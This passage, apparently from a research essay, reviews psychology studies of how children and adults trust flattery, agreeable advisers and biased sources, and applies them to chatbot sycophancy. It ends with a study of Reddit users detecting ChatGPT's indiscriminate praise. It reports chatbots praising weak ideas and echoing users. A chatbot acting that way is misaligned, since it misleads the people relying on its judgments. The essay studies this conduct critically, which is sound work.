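Other experiments make children look much easier to flatter. In research that Asaba and colleagues cite, preschoolers credited nice people with knowledge even when those people had not been able to see the thing in question. Young children do understand expertise. Jarrett (2013), in *Young children trust kindness over expertise*, reports that four- and five-year-olds expect an eagle expert to know about birds in general. Yet Landrum, Mills and Johnston found that three- to five-year-olds believed a nice person with no expertise over a mean expert, even on the expert's own subject, according to Croce and Boseovski (2020), in *Trait or testimony?*

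Children also believe praise of other people's work more readily than criticism. Boseovski, Marble and Hughes (2016, *Role of Expertise, Consensus, and Informational Valence in Children's Performance Judgments*) told 96 children, nearly all aged four to eight, about another child's picture and another child's music. An expert, a child who had taken many classes, judged the work very good or very bad, and one or three untrained children disagreed. Participants sided with the expert about 95% of the time when the expert praised the work, but about 19% of the time when the expert called it very bad. Almost all the participants thought the work was good, though none had seen or heard it.

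Croce and Boseovski told 123 children aged four to eight about two characters who had both taken many art classes. The nice character called a painting very bad, and the mean character called it very good. About four in five children believed the mean character. Four-year-olds divided almost evenly, but nearly all the eight-year-olds believed the praise, so children do not seem to grow out of a preference for praise in the early school years. When asked about friendship, however, children tended to choose the nice character.

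Asaba and colleagues reply that the children in such studies could not judge whether the speakers' opinions were reliable. Boseovski and colleagues deliberately hid the work so that participants would rely on what others said about it. A child who cannot check the quality of the work has little to go on except the speaker's manner and a general expectation that things are good.

An earlier experiment suggests that seeing which speaker is right may not be enough for children to discount unreliable praise. In *Trust in testimony about strangers*, Boseovski (2012) showed 109 children aged three to seven four videos of people behaving well or badly, such as helping to build a sandcastle or knocking one down. After each video, one speaker correctly described the person as nice or mean, and another described them incorrectly. The two speakers then disagreed about strangers whose behaviour the children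 had not seen. Children agreed with the reliable speaker 75.2% of the time when she called a stranger nice, but only 38.5% of the time when she called one mean.

The result is weaker evidence against Asaba and colleagues than it first appears. Each child had seen either four kind people or four unkind ones, because younger children in a pilot study sometimes struggled with a mixture. A child who had heard the reliable speaker call four kind people nice had no way of knowing whether the speaker could recognise an unkind one. Similarly, an author who shows a chatbot only good drafts can't tell whether its praise depends on their quality. Children also gave the bad news some weight. When the reliable speaker had said "mean", about 61% of answers were "nice", compared with 87.5% in a separate group that heard no opinions.

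The tracing task also attached a compliment to both envelopes, so a preference for good news could not favour either, whereas siding with the critic in the studies by Boseovski and colleagues meant accepting that something was bad. The selective teacher was gentle too, calling bad work "okay". Gentleness seems to matter, because most children sided with the expert when Boseovski and colleagues repeated their study with 48 children and had the expert say that the picture or music still needed work and had some mistakes. Half of them mentioned expertise when explaining their choice, compared with about one in eleven before. A child who trusts a selective teacher's praise might still reject her blunt criticism if a flatterer disagrees with it.

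Telling children about a speaker's record may help them decide whom to trust. A researcher interviewed by the Yale Daily News described a study in which niceness distracted children until experimenters told them which of two people was smart and gave right answers. The children then trusted that person all the time.

### What made the tracing task easy

The children in the tracing experiments could see how good Johnny's work was. The researchers made sure of this by showing each child two pairs of tracings beforehand and including only children who picked the better tracing both times. Asaba and colleagues acknowledge that even adults are rarely so certain about the quality of their own work.

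When children cannot check what a speaker says, they look for other signs of knowledge. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) had one puppet explain that "a dibleur is a dibleur" and another that "a dibleur is a bird". The word is invented, so the children, aged 4 to 11, could not tell whether the second puppet was right, but 98 of 114 still thought it was better at explaining things. A different group turned against the second puppet when its statements were plainly false, such as calling a bird a shoe.

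Children therefore do rate a speaker lower for saying nothing informative. But "a dibleur is a dibleur" is obviously empty, whereas "that's great" sounds like a real judgement until the listener learns that the speaker says it about everything. In a second study, with 159 children, Bernard and colleagues found that children thought speakers who gave more detail knew more, again without any evidence that the details were true. If people treat praise in the same way, a detailed compliment, like ChatGPT's for excrement on a stick, could earn undeserved trust.

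The children in the tracing task also saw two contrasting teachers, one after the other, and the contrast probably helped. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) asked children to rate a teacher who gave full information and another who left some out. Six- and seven-year-olds could tell them apart in either order, but four- and five-year-olds could do so only when they saw the fully informative teacher first. In everyday life, children rarely have to choose between two informants, as Ronfard and Lane (2019) note in *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*.

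In *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon first showed 34 preschoolers an example of excellent teaching. With that example to compare against, the children gave lower ratings to teachers who left out more of what a toy could do. They were more lenient with teachers who left things out because they didn't know about them. Users may be similarly lenient with a chatbot if they think it praised a weak plan because it lacked information about the market.

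A child with only one source can do much worse. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an experimenter told some three-year-olds the wrong location for a sticker, and they kept believing her on later turns. Others, who saw her silently mark the wrong place with an arrow, soon learned to look in the opposite one. These children were younger than those in the tracing experiments, but someone who uses a single chatbot also lacks a better source to compare it with.

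Because each child had two teachers to compare, the researchers measured only which compliment the child preferred to rely on. A child who chose the selective teacher's envelope may still have believed that both tracings were great. A chatbot user usually has one compliment and has to decide how much to trust it, which the experiments did not test.

Children may judge machines differently from how they judge teachers. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* extends the research on conflicting claims to how children and adults choose between a teacher and the internet. This is closer to a chatbot user's situation, but the internet combines many sources, so a child cannot learn its pattern of praise as they might learn a teacher's.

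The praise in the videos was for Johnny's work. The children had no reason to hope his tracings were good, and could easily see that three were not. Asaba and colleagues leave open whether children would learn as well from praise for their own work, which they tend to overrate. A child who believes all six of their own tracings are good will think a teacher who praises all six is right.

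## How adults adjust to an adviser's record and bias

Unlike the tracing experiments, experiments on adults can measure how much weight people give advice. Participants estimate something, such as the year of a historical event, see an adviser's estimate and then give a final answer. The change between their two answers shows how much the advice influenced them. Researchers can also vary the adviser's accuracy and whether participants learn the right answers, to see what people need in order to discount a bad adviser.

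### Measuring the weight of advice

The usual measure is how far the participant moves towards the adviser, as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a founder expects 10,000 customers, an adviser forecasts 2,000, and the founder settles on 7,600. The founder has moved 2,400 of the possible 8,000 toward the adviser's forecast, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the adviser, and a weight of 1 means adopting the adviser's figure.

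If a founder estimates 10,000 and the adviser gives the same number, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. When the two nearly agree, a small revision can produce a large weight. A founder who hears 9,900 and settles on 9,800 has a weight of 2. A sycophant mostly agrees, so researchers have to look for the effect of its agreement in people's confidence.

An AI's agreement can make people much more confident in their own judgment. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to diagnose eight patients from short descriptions, choosing among three illnesses and rating their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded AI recommendation then agreed with them in four cases and disagreed in the other four. Agreement raised average confidence from 4.46 to 5.42, although almost nobody changed their diagnosis. The software had set in advance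 when the AI would agree, whatever the participant chose, so its agreement was no evidence that the diagnosis was right (a likelihood ratio of 1). Participants could not know this, and those who took the AI for a competent symptom checker had reason to feel surer, because agreement from such a checker is real evidence.

Disagreement seemed to affect confidence much less than agreement did, lowering it only from 4.42 to 4.34. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute the imbalance to confirmation bias, but the average combines two groups. In 45.7% of these cases, participants switched diagnosis, so their second rating was about a different illness. When they kept their own diagnosis, their confidence fell by 0.36, still much less than the 0.96 they gained from agreement. But this comparison probably exaggerates the imbalance, because the participants whom the AI had made most doubtful had presumably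 switched.

The recommendation came in a human-like voice in half the cases and a machine-like voice in the rest. Participants rated the human-like voice as more trustworthy, but the researchers detected no difference in influence between the two voices.

### Learning from outcomes

People who learn the right answers can use them to judge an adviser. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of how much weight people gave advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They formed a view of each adviser quickly but revised it unevenly, so an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

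Favouring one's own opinion over an adviser's does not protect against a sycophant, because a sycophant repeats the user's opinion. The uneven way people revise their trust in an adviser is more promising. A user who once catches a chatbot praising a bad plan may trust its praise much less afterwards, which is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule.

However, an adviser that always agrees with the user can have a record that looks good, because it is right exactly as often as the user is. If the user is right 71% of the time, so is the adviser, even though it has never corrected a mistake. To detect the constant agreement, the user has to look at the occasions when they were wrong, because the adviser was wrong on all of them too.

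### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Often the right answer arrives late or never. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people then judge advisers by how often they agree with them. This is sensible if the adviser reaches opinions independently. On questions with two possible answers, let *a* be the chance that the person is right and *b* the chance that the adviser is. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

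agreement rate = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

If a person is right 71% of the time, an adviser with 80% accuracy will agree with them 62.6% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy will agree 54.2% of the time. The person can therefore use agreement to identify the better adviser, although a 20-point gap in accuracy shrinks to about 8 points in agreement. Someone who is only guessing can't do this, because every independent adviser will agree with them half the time.

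The formula also limits how often an independent adviser can agree with this person. Even a perfect adviser would agree only 71% of the time, because the person is wrong the rest of the time. An adviser who agrees 95% of the time therefore can't be independent. A user could catch a sycophant this way, but only if they know how often they are wrong. A user who expects to be right 95% of the time will think the sycophant is an almost perfect adviser.

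Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people also take account of how sure they were of their own answers. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer would give an adviser who agrees a 90% chance of being right, and one who disagrees a 10% chance. Averaging these chances over many questions gives an estimate of the adviser's accuracy. If a person feels 90% sure of every answer but is right only 71% of the time, this method would make a sycophant who always agrees appear 90% accurate, when its true accuracy is 71%. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time would appear only 60% accurate.

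The researchers tested the idea in three experiments. Participants judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, received advice from a virtual adviser and answered again. The software adjusted the difficulty to keep their first answers about 71% correct. About half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others did not. Participants rated the advisers every few rounds. The researchers measured each adviser's influence separately, as the change in participants' confidence after advice, because this measure works whether the adviser agrees or disagrees with the participant.

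In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' judgements were independent of the participants'. Advisers who were right 80% of the time had more influence than those who were right 60%, even among participants who never learned the outcomes. Honest advisers can thus gain trust without a visible track record.

The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated advisers' agreement from their accuracy. The clearest contrast among its four advisers was between the "corrector" and the "echo". Both agreed with about 79% of participants' right answers, but the corrector agreed with only 17% of their wrong answers, while the echo agreed with 83%. Overall, the corrector was right 80% of the time and agreed 60% of the time, while the echo was right 60% of the time and agreed 80% of the time.

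Participants who did not learn the outcomes rated advisers by how often the advisers agreed with them, and accuracy had no reliable effect on their ratings. Such users would rate an adviser highly for simply repeating their views. When participants did learn the outcomes, accuracy affected their ratings more than agreement did, although they still gave some credit for agreement.

Advisers had more influence if they were accurate, and also if they were agreeable. The researchers found no reliable sign that learning the outcomes changed this. The feedback clearly improved what people thought of the advisers, but it may have done less to change whom they followed. With 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

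In the third experiment, three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but at different moments. Without feedback on the outcomes, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree when they were already confident. With feedback, they rated that adviser lowest and preferred one who tended to agree when they were unsure, and whose advice was therefore more informative. Not every comparison was statistically significant among the 48 people analysed, but the result suggests that people with feedback can notice whether an adviser adds anything. They would need to do this to discount an adviser who has a good record but only repeats what they already think.

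In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) let people choose their adviser. Across nine experiments, 360 participants got to know two advisers and then decided, question by question, which one to hear from. Some judged dots and others dated historical events. The table shows how often they chose the adviser named first in each row, with 50% meaning no preference.

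| Choice of adviser | Dots, no outcomes | Dates, no outcomes | Dates, with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeable over less agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Agreeable over accurate | 46% | 51% | 17% |

The bottom row is the closest to a choice between a sycophant and an honest critic. In the dots version, the agreeable adviser endorsed 80% of participants' answers whether they were right or wrong, so its agreement had a likelihood ratio of 1. The accurate adviser endorsed 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so its agreement had a ratio of 4. Jaquiery and Yeung had expected people who weren't shown outcomes to prefer the agreeable adviser, but participants showed no overall preference. Some always chose the agreeable adviser and others the accurate one. One possible reason is that participants became suspicious of an adviser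 who agreed with them even when they were very unsure.

In the dates version, the agreeable adviser usually gave a year close to the participant's own. Its answers and the participants' first estimates were both off by about 16 years on average, while the accurate adviser's answers were off by 4. After 10 to 15 questions with each adviser, participants who had learned the outcomes chose the accurate one 83% of the time.

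This is good evidence that people can quickly learn from outcomes to avoid an adviser that echoes them, but the conditions were unusually favourable. One adviser was about four times as accurate as the other, the right answer appeared at once, and few people have much pride at stake in dating a historical event. As in the tracing experiments, participants also had two sources to compare. The advisers were simple programs that produced a year or a verdict, unlike a chatbot that gives reasons. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues used an AI adviser, but they treated no diagnosis as correct and gave no outcomes, so their study can't show whether feedback would have limited the rise in confidence.

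### When people know that an adviser is biased

A user who doesn't know an adviser's track record may still know that the adviser has a reason to mislead. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, concluded that people discount such advice too little even when they know about the conflict of interest, and that disclosing the conflict can make the advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details of the experiment, which involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, read the suggestion and made their own estimate. They earned more if their estimate was accurate.

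Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and some of the estimators they advised were told about this incentive in large type under the suggestion. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
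| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between the two | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00 under disclosure, but the gap between suggestion and estimate widened by only $2.47, which was not statistically significant. Cain's explanation is that disclosure gave advisers a reason to exaggerate, to offset the discount they expected, and eased their guilt because the estimator had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore discussed both mechanisms again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

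The jars are a poor test of whether estimators discounted enough, because people tended to undervalue them and inflated advice was often nearer the truth. The average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right, though individual errors were larger. Cain therefore ran a second study, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses, which they were less prone to undervalue. This time, disclosure led people to discount the advice significantly, which tended to improve their estimates. But advisers paid for high estimates raised their average suggestion from about $236,000 to $255,000 when they had to disclose that incentive.

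The recipients' half of the problem may carry over to AI, but the advisers' half may not, because a chatbot does not normally flatter a user more when the user has read about sycophancy. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. When asked for the population of the United States, then 281 million, they saw either 422 million or 141 million. Some read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up, or down. Answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

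A disclosure may reveal the direction of an adviser's bias but not its size. People may also assume their own adviser is unbiased. Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few could imagine that their own doctor was affected.

Estimators in the coin experiment did not earn more after they began learning the outcomes. They averaged $1.35 a round in the last three rounds, when the researchers announced the jars' true values, compared with $1.64 before, a difference that could easily be chance. They had little opportunity to learn how much any one adviser exaggerated, because there were only three such rounds and an estimator could get a different adviser in each.

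Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending earlier work, but the explanation fits the tracing experiments, where most adults relied less on a teacher they had just watched praise three plainly bad tracings. A chatbot's flattery is rarely this obvious to a user, because some of the work the chatbot praises is good.

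### Forgetting what the adviser leaves out

Some people correct for a biased source almost perfectly. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) describes an experiment with a source that favours what its audience already thinks. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The source then showed them every remaining number on the side of 100 they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only when needed to show at least three.

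Suppose the first number is 130, so the participant guesses "above", and the source then shows 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 125. But the two hidden numbers must be below 100, where the possible values average 70, so the best estimate for all six is about 107. All participants had to answer questions about the source's rule correctly before starting, so they had what they needed to make this correction.

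Many participants didn't correct for the hidden numbers. Among those who followed a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers completely. An average weight of advice could easily hide such a split. If half of a chatbot's users ignored its praise and half took it at face value, the average would make everyone look moderately sceptical.

Enke's further experiments suggest that the two groups differed mainly in whether the hidden numbers came to mind. A reminder to think about them roughly halved the neglect. People neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average, even when working out a hidden number was no harder. Many people also ignored numbers that the computer had left out at random, even though they knew what those numbers would be on average and had no bias to correct.

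*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong evidence of the same neglect of selection in an investment game where players could learn from others' results. The error was worse when the other players were more sophisticated, perhaps because skilful investors choose better projects, so the results on view are more favourable.

The criticisms a chatbot leaves out when it praises an author's work are like the hidden numbers in Enke's experiment. An author who asks what a frank editor would have added at least brings those criticisms to mind, but this is harder than what Enke's participants had to do, because they knew exactly how many numbers were missing and roughly what they were. A long, detailed reply might make matters worse by giving the author more to think about, as the awkward numbers did.

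## Why flattery works on the person it is aimed at

Participants in the adviser experiments estimated dates, numbers of dots and the coins in jars, and had little reason to hope for any particular answer. People who ask about their own work usually hope for one. Flattery is the best-known form of ingratiation, which is behaviour intended to make another person like you. Psychologists' experiments on ingratiation suggest that people who receive a compliment tend to be less suspicious of it than people who overhear it.

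### Receiving a compliment and overhearing one

Researchers often have some participants receive compliments while others watch the same exchange, then ask both groups what they think of the flatterer. Vonk explains in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* that observers notice ingratiation quickly, especially when the flatterer depends on the person being flattered for something. The recipient enjoys the compliment and has little motive to question it.

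In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), a series of experiments with college students, Roos Vonk compared people who were flattered with people who observed the flattery. Participants generally liked the people who complimented them, whether or not they believed the compliments, according to ISHN's *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*. A chatbot user could likewise disbelieve a compliment and still warm to the chatbot.

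Observers seem to expect the person being flattered to be as suspicious of the flattery as they are. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports 13 studies with 4,612 participants in total. People who saw a leader do a favour for a flatterer often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery, and thought the leader less competent.

The gap could arise even without vanity. In the model by Bovens and Hartmann described earlier, a compliment raises someone's trust in a reviewer only if they already thought the chance that the work was good was higher than the chance that an unreliable reviewer would praise it. Suppose an author and a bystander both think that a reviewer has a 50% chance of being reliable and that an unreliable reviewer praises 70% of drafts. The author thinks the draft has an 80% chance of being good, and the bystander thinks 30%. After one compliment,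 the author's trust in the reviewer rises to 53% and the bystander's falls to 30%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and they disagree only because the author had a higher opinion of the draft.

The observer may also be the one who is biased. In *Observing Flattery*, Chan and Sengupta (2013) studied how people react when they see a salesperson give another customer a seemingly sincere compliment on their dress sense. The researchers compared participants' gut reactions, given under severe time pressure, with their considered ones. Observers could approve of the salesperson on reflection and still have a negative gut reaction, because they compared themselves with the customer. HKUST (2016), the researchers' university, attributes that reaction to envy. An observer's low opinion of a flatterer is therefore a poor guide to how suspicious the recipient should be.

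Sometimes the gap between the people flattered and observers is small or absent. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti had 63 Italian students read one of three versions of a speech by an invented candidate for a university board. In one version, the candidate spoke at the participants' own department and claimed to have always valued its students. In another, the candidate made the same claim at the philosophy department, to which no participant belonged. The third version contained no praise. Participants rated the candidate highest after praise for their own department and lowest after the speech without praise. Ratings after praise for the philosophers fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. In a second experiment, where the candidate addressed either students or farmers, flattery improved ratings among both the flattered group and the observers. One polite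 sentence to a crowd may be too mild to arouse suspicion.

Recipients can also learn to expect flattery. *Poisoned Praise* tests whether powerful people, who often hear compliments from subordinates, discount praise more than other people do. It argues that praise they discount can backfire by worsening their opinion of whoever gave it.

### How large the effect is

In the meta-analysis *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. The size of the effect depended on the tactic, how obvious it was, and whether the person judging was the target or an observer.

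The blog post *Political Skills which Increase Income* lists some of Gordon's figures, which come from 69 studies. They are values of Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The effect was 0.31 for flattery, 0.23 for agreeing with the other person's opinions, and only 0.05 for doing favours. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.31 means that someone picked at random from the flattered group would rate the other party more highly than someone picked at random from the comparison group about 59% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

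That advantage is modest, and it may not hold outside the laboratory. According to the post, the average effect of ingratiation in field studies was negative, but the setting no longer made a significant difference once Gordon accounted for how obvious the ingratiation was. Perhaps colleagues who see each other every day learn to recognise flattery and resent it. But people also choose whether to flatter their bosses, and if weaker workers do it more often, flattery will appear to harm careers even if it doesn't.

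Most of this research measures people's perception of the flatterer. It seldom measures whether they come to think better of their own work.

### A shop that compliments everyone's taste

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Chan and Sengupta had participants read a leaflet from a new department store that complimented them on their sense of style. Participants had no good reason to believe the praise, since the store had never met them and plainly wanted to sell them clothes. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, they overwhelmingly recognised the leaflet as flattery with an ulterior motive.

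HKUST (2010) describes research on whether a favourable first reaction to a shop's compliment survives once people recognise the shop's motive. The research distinguishes an explicit attitude, the opinion people reach after allowing for that motive, from an implicit attitude, an automatic reaction to the pleasure of the compliment. In one experiment, some participants had only five seconds to answer each question about the shop and its leaflet, while others could take as long as they liked. The hurried group rated both the leaflet and the shop's sincerity far more favourably.

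A second experiment tested whether the automatic reaction later affected behaviour. Participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who returned to choose three days later. Chan and Sengupta argue that the considered opinion had become harder to recall by then, so the automatic reaction had more influence.

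HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* describes another study, in which 55 students gave both quick and considered answers about a store and were asked about it again three days later. The quick answers better predicted how likely participants thought they were to shop there or join the store's club. The store was fictional, so the study measured intentions rather than purchases.

In another experiment, the researchers gave participants bad news about the store, such as high prices or a narrow range of clothes. This lowered the considered ratings but not the quick ones. Something similar may happen when a user reads that a chatbot is sycophantic, since labels seem to change how people rate an AI more than how much it influences them.

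The evidence that flattery can outlast suspicion is stronger than the evidence for two separate attitudes. The five-second limit made participants answer quickly, but not necessarily unconsciously, since they still read the question and knew they were rating the store. People may also be kinder to any shop when they have no time to think of objections. The coupon experiment is more persuasive because it included a store that did not flatter, but a sleeper effect could also explain its result. Participants may have had a single opinion of the store and, after three days, remembered the pleasant leaflet better than their reasons for distrusting it.

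Either explanation would be a problem for chatbot users. An author who dismisses a chatbot's compliment on Monday may remember on Thursday only that the chapter was well received. But the experiments measured participants' opinions of the shop, so they cannot show that participants came to see themselves as more stylish.

### Praise from a computer

Fogg and Nass (1997) came closer to testing this in *Silicon sycophants*. They had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. One group received what the researchers called sincere praise, which participants had reason to think reflected their performance. A second group received flattery, which they knew was unrelated to their performance. A third received plain feedback without praise.

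People in the flattery group felt better, enjoyed the interaction more, and thought more highly of both the computer and their own performance than people who received plain feedback. Their responses resembled those of the group that received sincere praise.

Participants' ratings of their own performance are the most important result here, because they show whether the praise influenced participants as well as how they perceived it. Praise that a person knows to be unrelated to performance has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change their opinion of how they did. If the result is right, participants knew enough to discount the praise and still did not. Perhaps, though, the people who received plain feedback took the lack of praise as mild criticism and rated themselves lower, which could produce a difference between the groups even if the flattery had no effect.

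The experiment also had only about 14 people in each group, so it would have missed a difference of three-quarters of a standard deviation about half the time. Gordon's average effect for flattery was less than half that size. The similarity between the sincere-praise and flattery groups is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of praise work equally well. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect, because only large differences reach statistical significance.

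Later studies broadly support the finding that people like a flattering computer, with some exceptions. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* mentions two of these studies. Johnson, Gardner and colleagues found that people responded to a computer's flattery much as they would to a person's, but only if they had a lot of experience with computers. If that result is reliable, being familiar with the technology doesn't protect people from its flattery. Lee found that flattery improved people's overall impression of a computer and their ratings of its performance.

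In *Sincere praise and flattery*, Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2023) gave students both selective and indiscriminate praise for their own performance. Students searched a grid of letters for a "T" among many "L"s, and one of three coloured cartoon faces then responded to their answer. When the answer was correct, one face said "Excellent! Nice" if it had been fast and "Excellent! But slow" if it had been slow. The second said "Excellent! Nice" in both cases. The third displayed only a row of Xs. An answer counted as fast if it was quicker than the student's own earlier average.

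The 31 students in the analysis noticed the difference. After 90 practice rounds, and again after 144 more in a brain scanner, they answered questions about each face. They rated the first face's comments as more dependent on their performance than the second's. They also liked the first face more and were more pleased by its comments, even though only the second face praised slow answers without criticism. This is encouraging because the students recognised indiscriminate praise aimed at themselves, whereas children in the tracing experiments had judged only praise for another child's work.

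The flattering face still did better than the row of Xs on both pleasure and liking. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about wanting praise had a weaker preference for the honest face (a correlation of −0.42).

Conditions were again unusually favorable for learning to discount praise. The researchers told students beforehand that the faces would give different kinds of feedback, and the students could compare them over many rounds within minutes. Nobody had much pride at stake in finding a letter quickly. The questionnaire had no question about how well students thought they had done, so it cannot show whether they discounted the flattering face's praise when judging themselves.

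In the brain scans, the right nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to rewards, was more active during the honest face's comments than during the flattering face's. But neither kind of praise produced significantly different activity there than the row of Xs did, so the scans give no clear evidence that the flattery was rewarding.

*When Flattery Backfires* reports an experiment in which an AI sales agent recommended products to 167 participants and flattered them either a lot or a little. The more flattering agent seemed warmer but less authentic. Both impressions helped to explain participants' attitudes to the brand and their intentions to buy, and the pattern was the same for luxury and mass-market brands. Users might therefore like a chatbot's warmth while doubting its sincerity, and a single overall rating could hide this conflict.

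### Four explanations for the effect

Recipients may respond well to flattery because they believe it. Most people think fairly well of themselves, so compliments often match what they already think. This probably explains much of flattery's success in everyday life, where some compliments are sincere and the recipient cannot easily tell which. But it does not explain why Vonk's participants liked people whose compliments they thought untrue. It also fits poorly with Fogg and Nass's result, since their participants knew the computer had no basis for its praise.

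Another possibility is that people doubt a compliment only if they make the effort. Consistent with this, Chan and Sengupta's hurried participants gave warmer ratings than those with time to think. But even flattery that participants had recognised as such seemed to affect their choice of coupon three days later. Cavazza and Guidetti tested whether flattery works by making people think less. They asked students to list the thoughts they had while reading the candidate's speech. Students whose department the candidate had praised wrote about as much as the others, and were no more or less suspicious of the candidate's motives. This counts against that explanation, though 19 of the 63 students did not complete the list.

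The remaining two explanations concern feelings. A compliment may put people in a good mood, which makes them think better of whatever they are judging. Or it may satisfy self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself, so that people welcome it even from a doubtful source. Chan and Sengupta tried to isolate the second motive. Before reading the leaflet, some participants wrote about a trait they valued in themselves, and others wrote about something they would like to change. Those who had written about a valued trait gave the store lower quick ratings than those who had not done the exercise, while flattery worked better on those who had criticized themselves.

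This result makes sense if people who already feel good about themselves have less need of the compliment. It is difficult to explain by belief alone, because people who have just been thinking about their own merits should, if anything, find a compliment more plausible. A simple mood explanation doesn't fit either, because writing about a good quality ought to cheer people up and make them kinder to the store. Mood could still play some part, since a compliment may do less for someone who is already cheerful. The test also relied on the quick ratings, so it shares their limitations.

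Self-enhancement cannot fully explain the effect either, because in Cavazza and Guidetti's second experiment, flattery also improved the candidate's standing with people who were not its targets. The researchers suggest that listeners attribute the kindness of a remark to the speaker, so someone who speaks well of others seems likeable. A chatbot could benefit in the same way from praising its user's colleagues or favourite authors.

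Reciprocity, which Rogers and colleagues list among the reasons people reward flatterers, probably matters less with machines. A compliment from an employee can make a boss feel obliged to return the favour, but few people feel obliged to a printed leaflet. If the need for reassurance matters more than reciprocity, how easily users are flattered will depend on how they feel. An author who shows a chatbot a chapter just after a publisher has rejected it may be much easier to flatter than they would have been a week earlier.

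## Whether AI users notice flattery and trust it less

Some people notice, without being warned, that their chatbot praises everything. To study how they do it, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. They found the posts by searching for 73 words and phrases related to sycophancy.

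### How Reddit users test for flattery

Wording was the easiest sign of flattery to spot. Users complained that ChatGPT opened its replies with "Beautiful" or "Perfect", and one who wanted a direct answer to a programming question kept getting praise for asking it. Frequent compliments alone are weak evidence of flattery, though, because an honest reviewer would also often praise someone who mostly submits good work.

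Other users ran better tests. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately suggested weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them anyway. Users who run such a test know the right answer in advance, unlike in ordinary use, so praise for even a few weak ideas is strong evidence that the AI is sycophantic.

Some users pretended to be someone else to see whether ChatGPT's opinion depended on who was asking, much as Sharma and colleagues did. Others put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or checked ChatGPT's answer against a search engine or a book. This gave them two sources to compare, as the children in the tracing experiments had, but it works only if the second is more selective than the first.

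Users also looked for contradictions. One noticed that ChatGPT would give an answer about dental care or car repairs and then reverse it the next time. A reversal shows that the answers are unreliable, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot was agreeing with the user, because chatbot replies also vary at random. Comparing versions from memory is even less reliable. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, although the notoriously flattering update came out in late April. The user may have had an earlier April version in mind.

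These posters are not typical users. The 54,014 people in the sample are about 0.5% of the forum's 11.2 million members, and the keyword search favoured discussions in which somebody had already noticed the flattery. People who believed the AI when it called their idea groundbreaking had no reason to start a thread about sycophancy. The study is good evidence of how people detect flattery, but not of how many do.

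Not everyone who noticed the flattery objected to it. Noshin and colleagues estimated, by counting emotional words, that about 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern. Some users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation knowingly sought affirming replies.

### Agreement that novices missed

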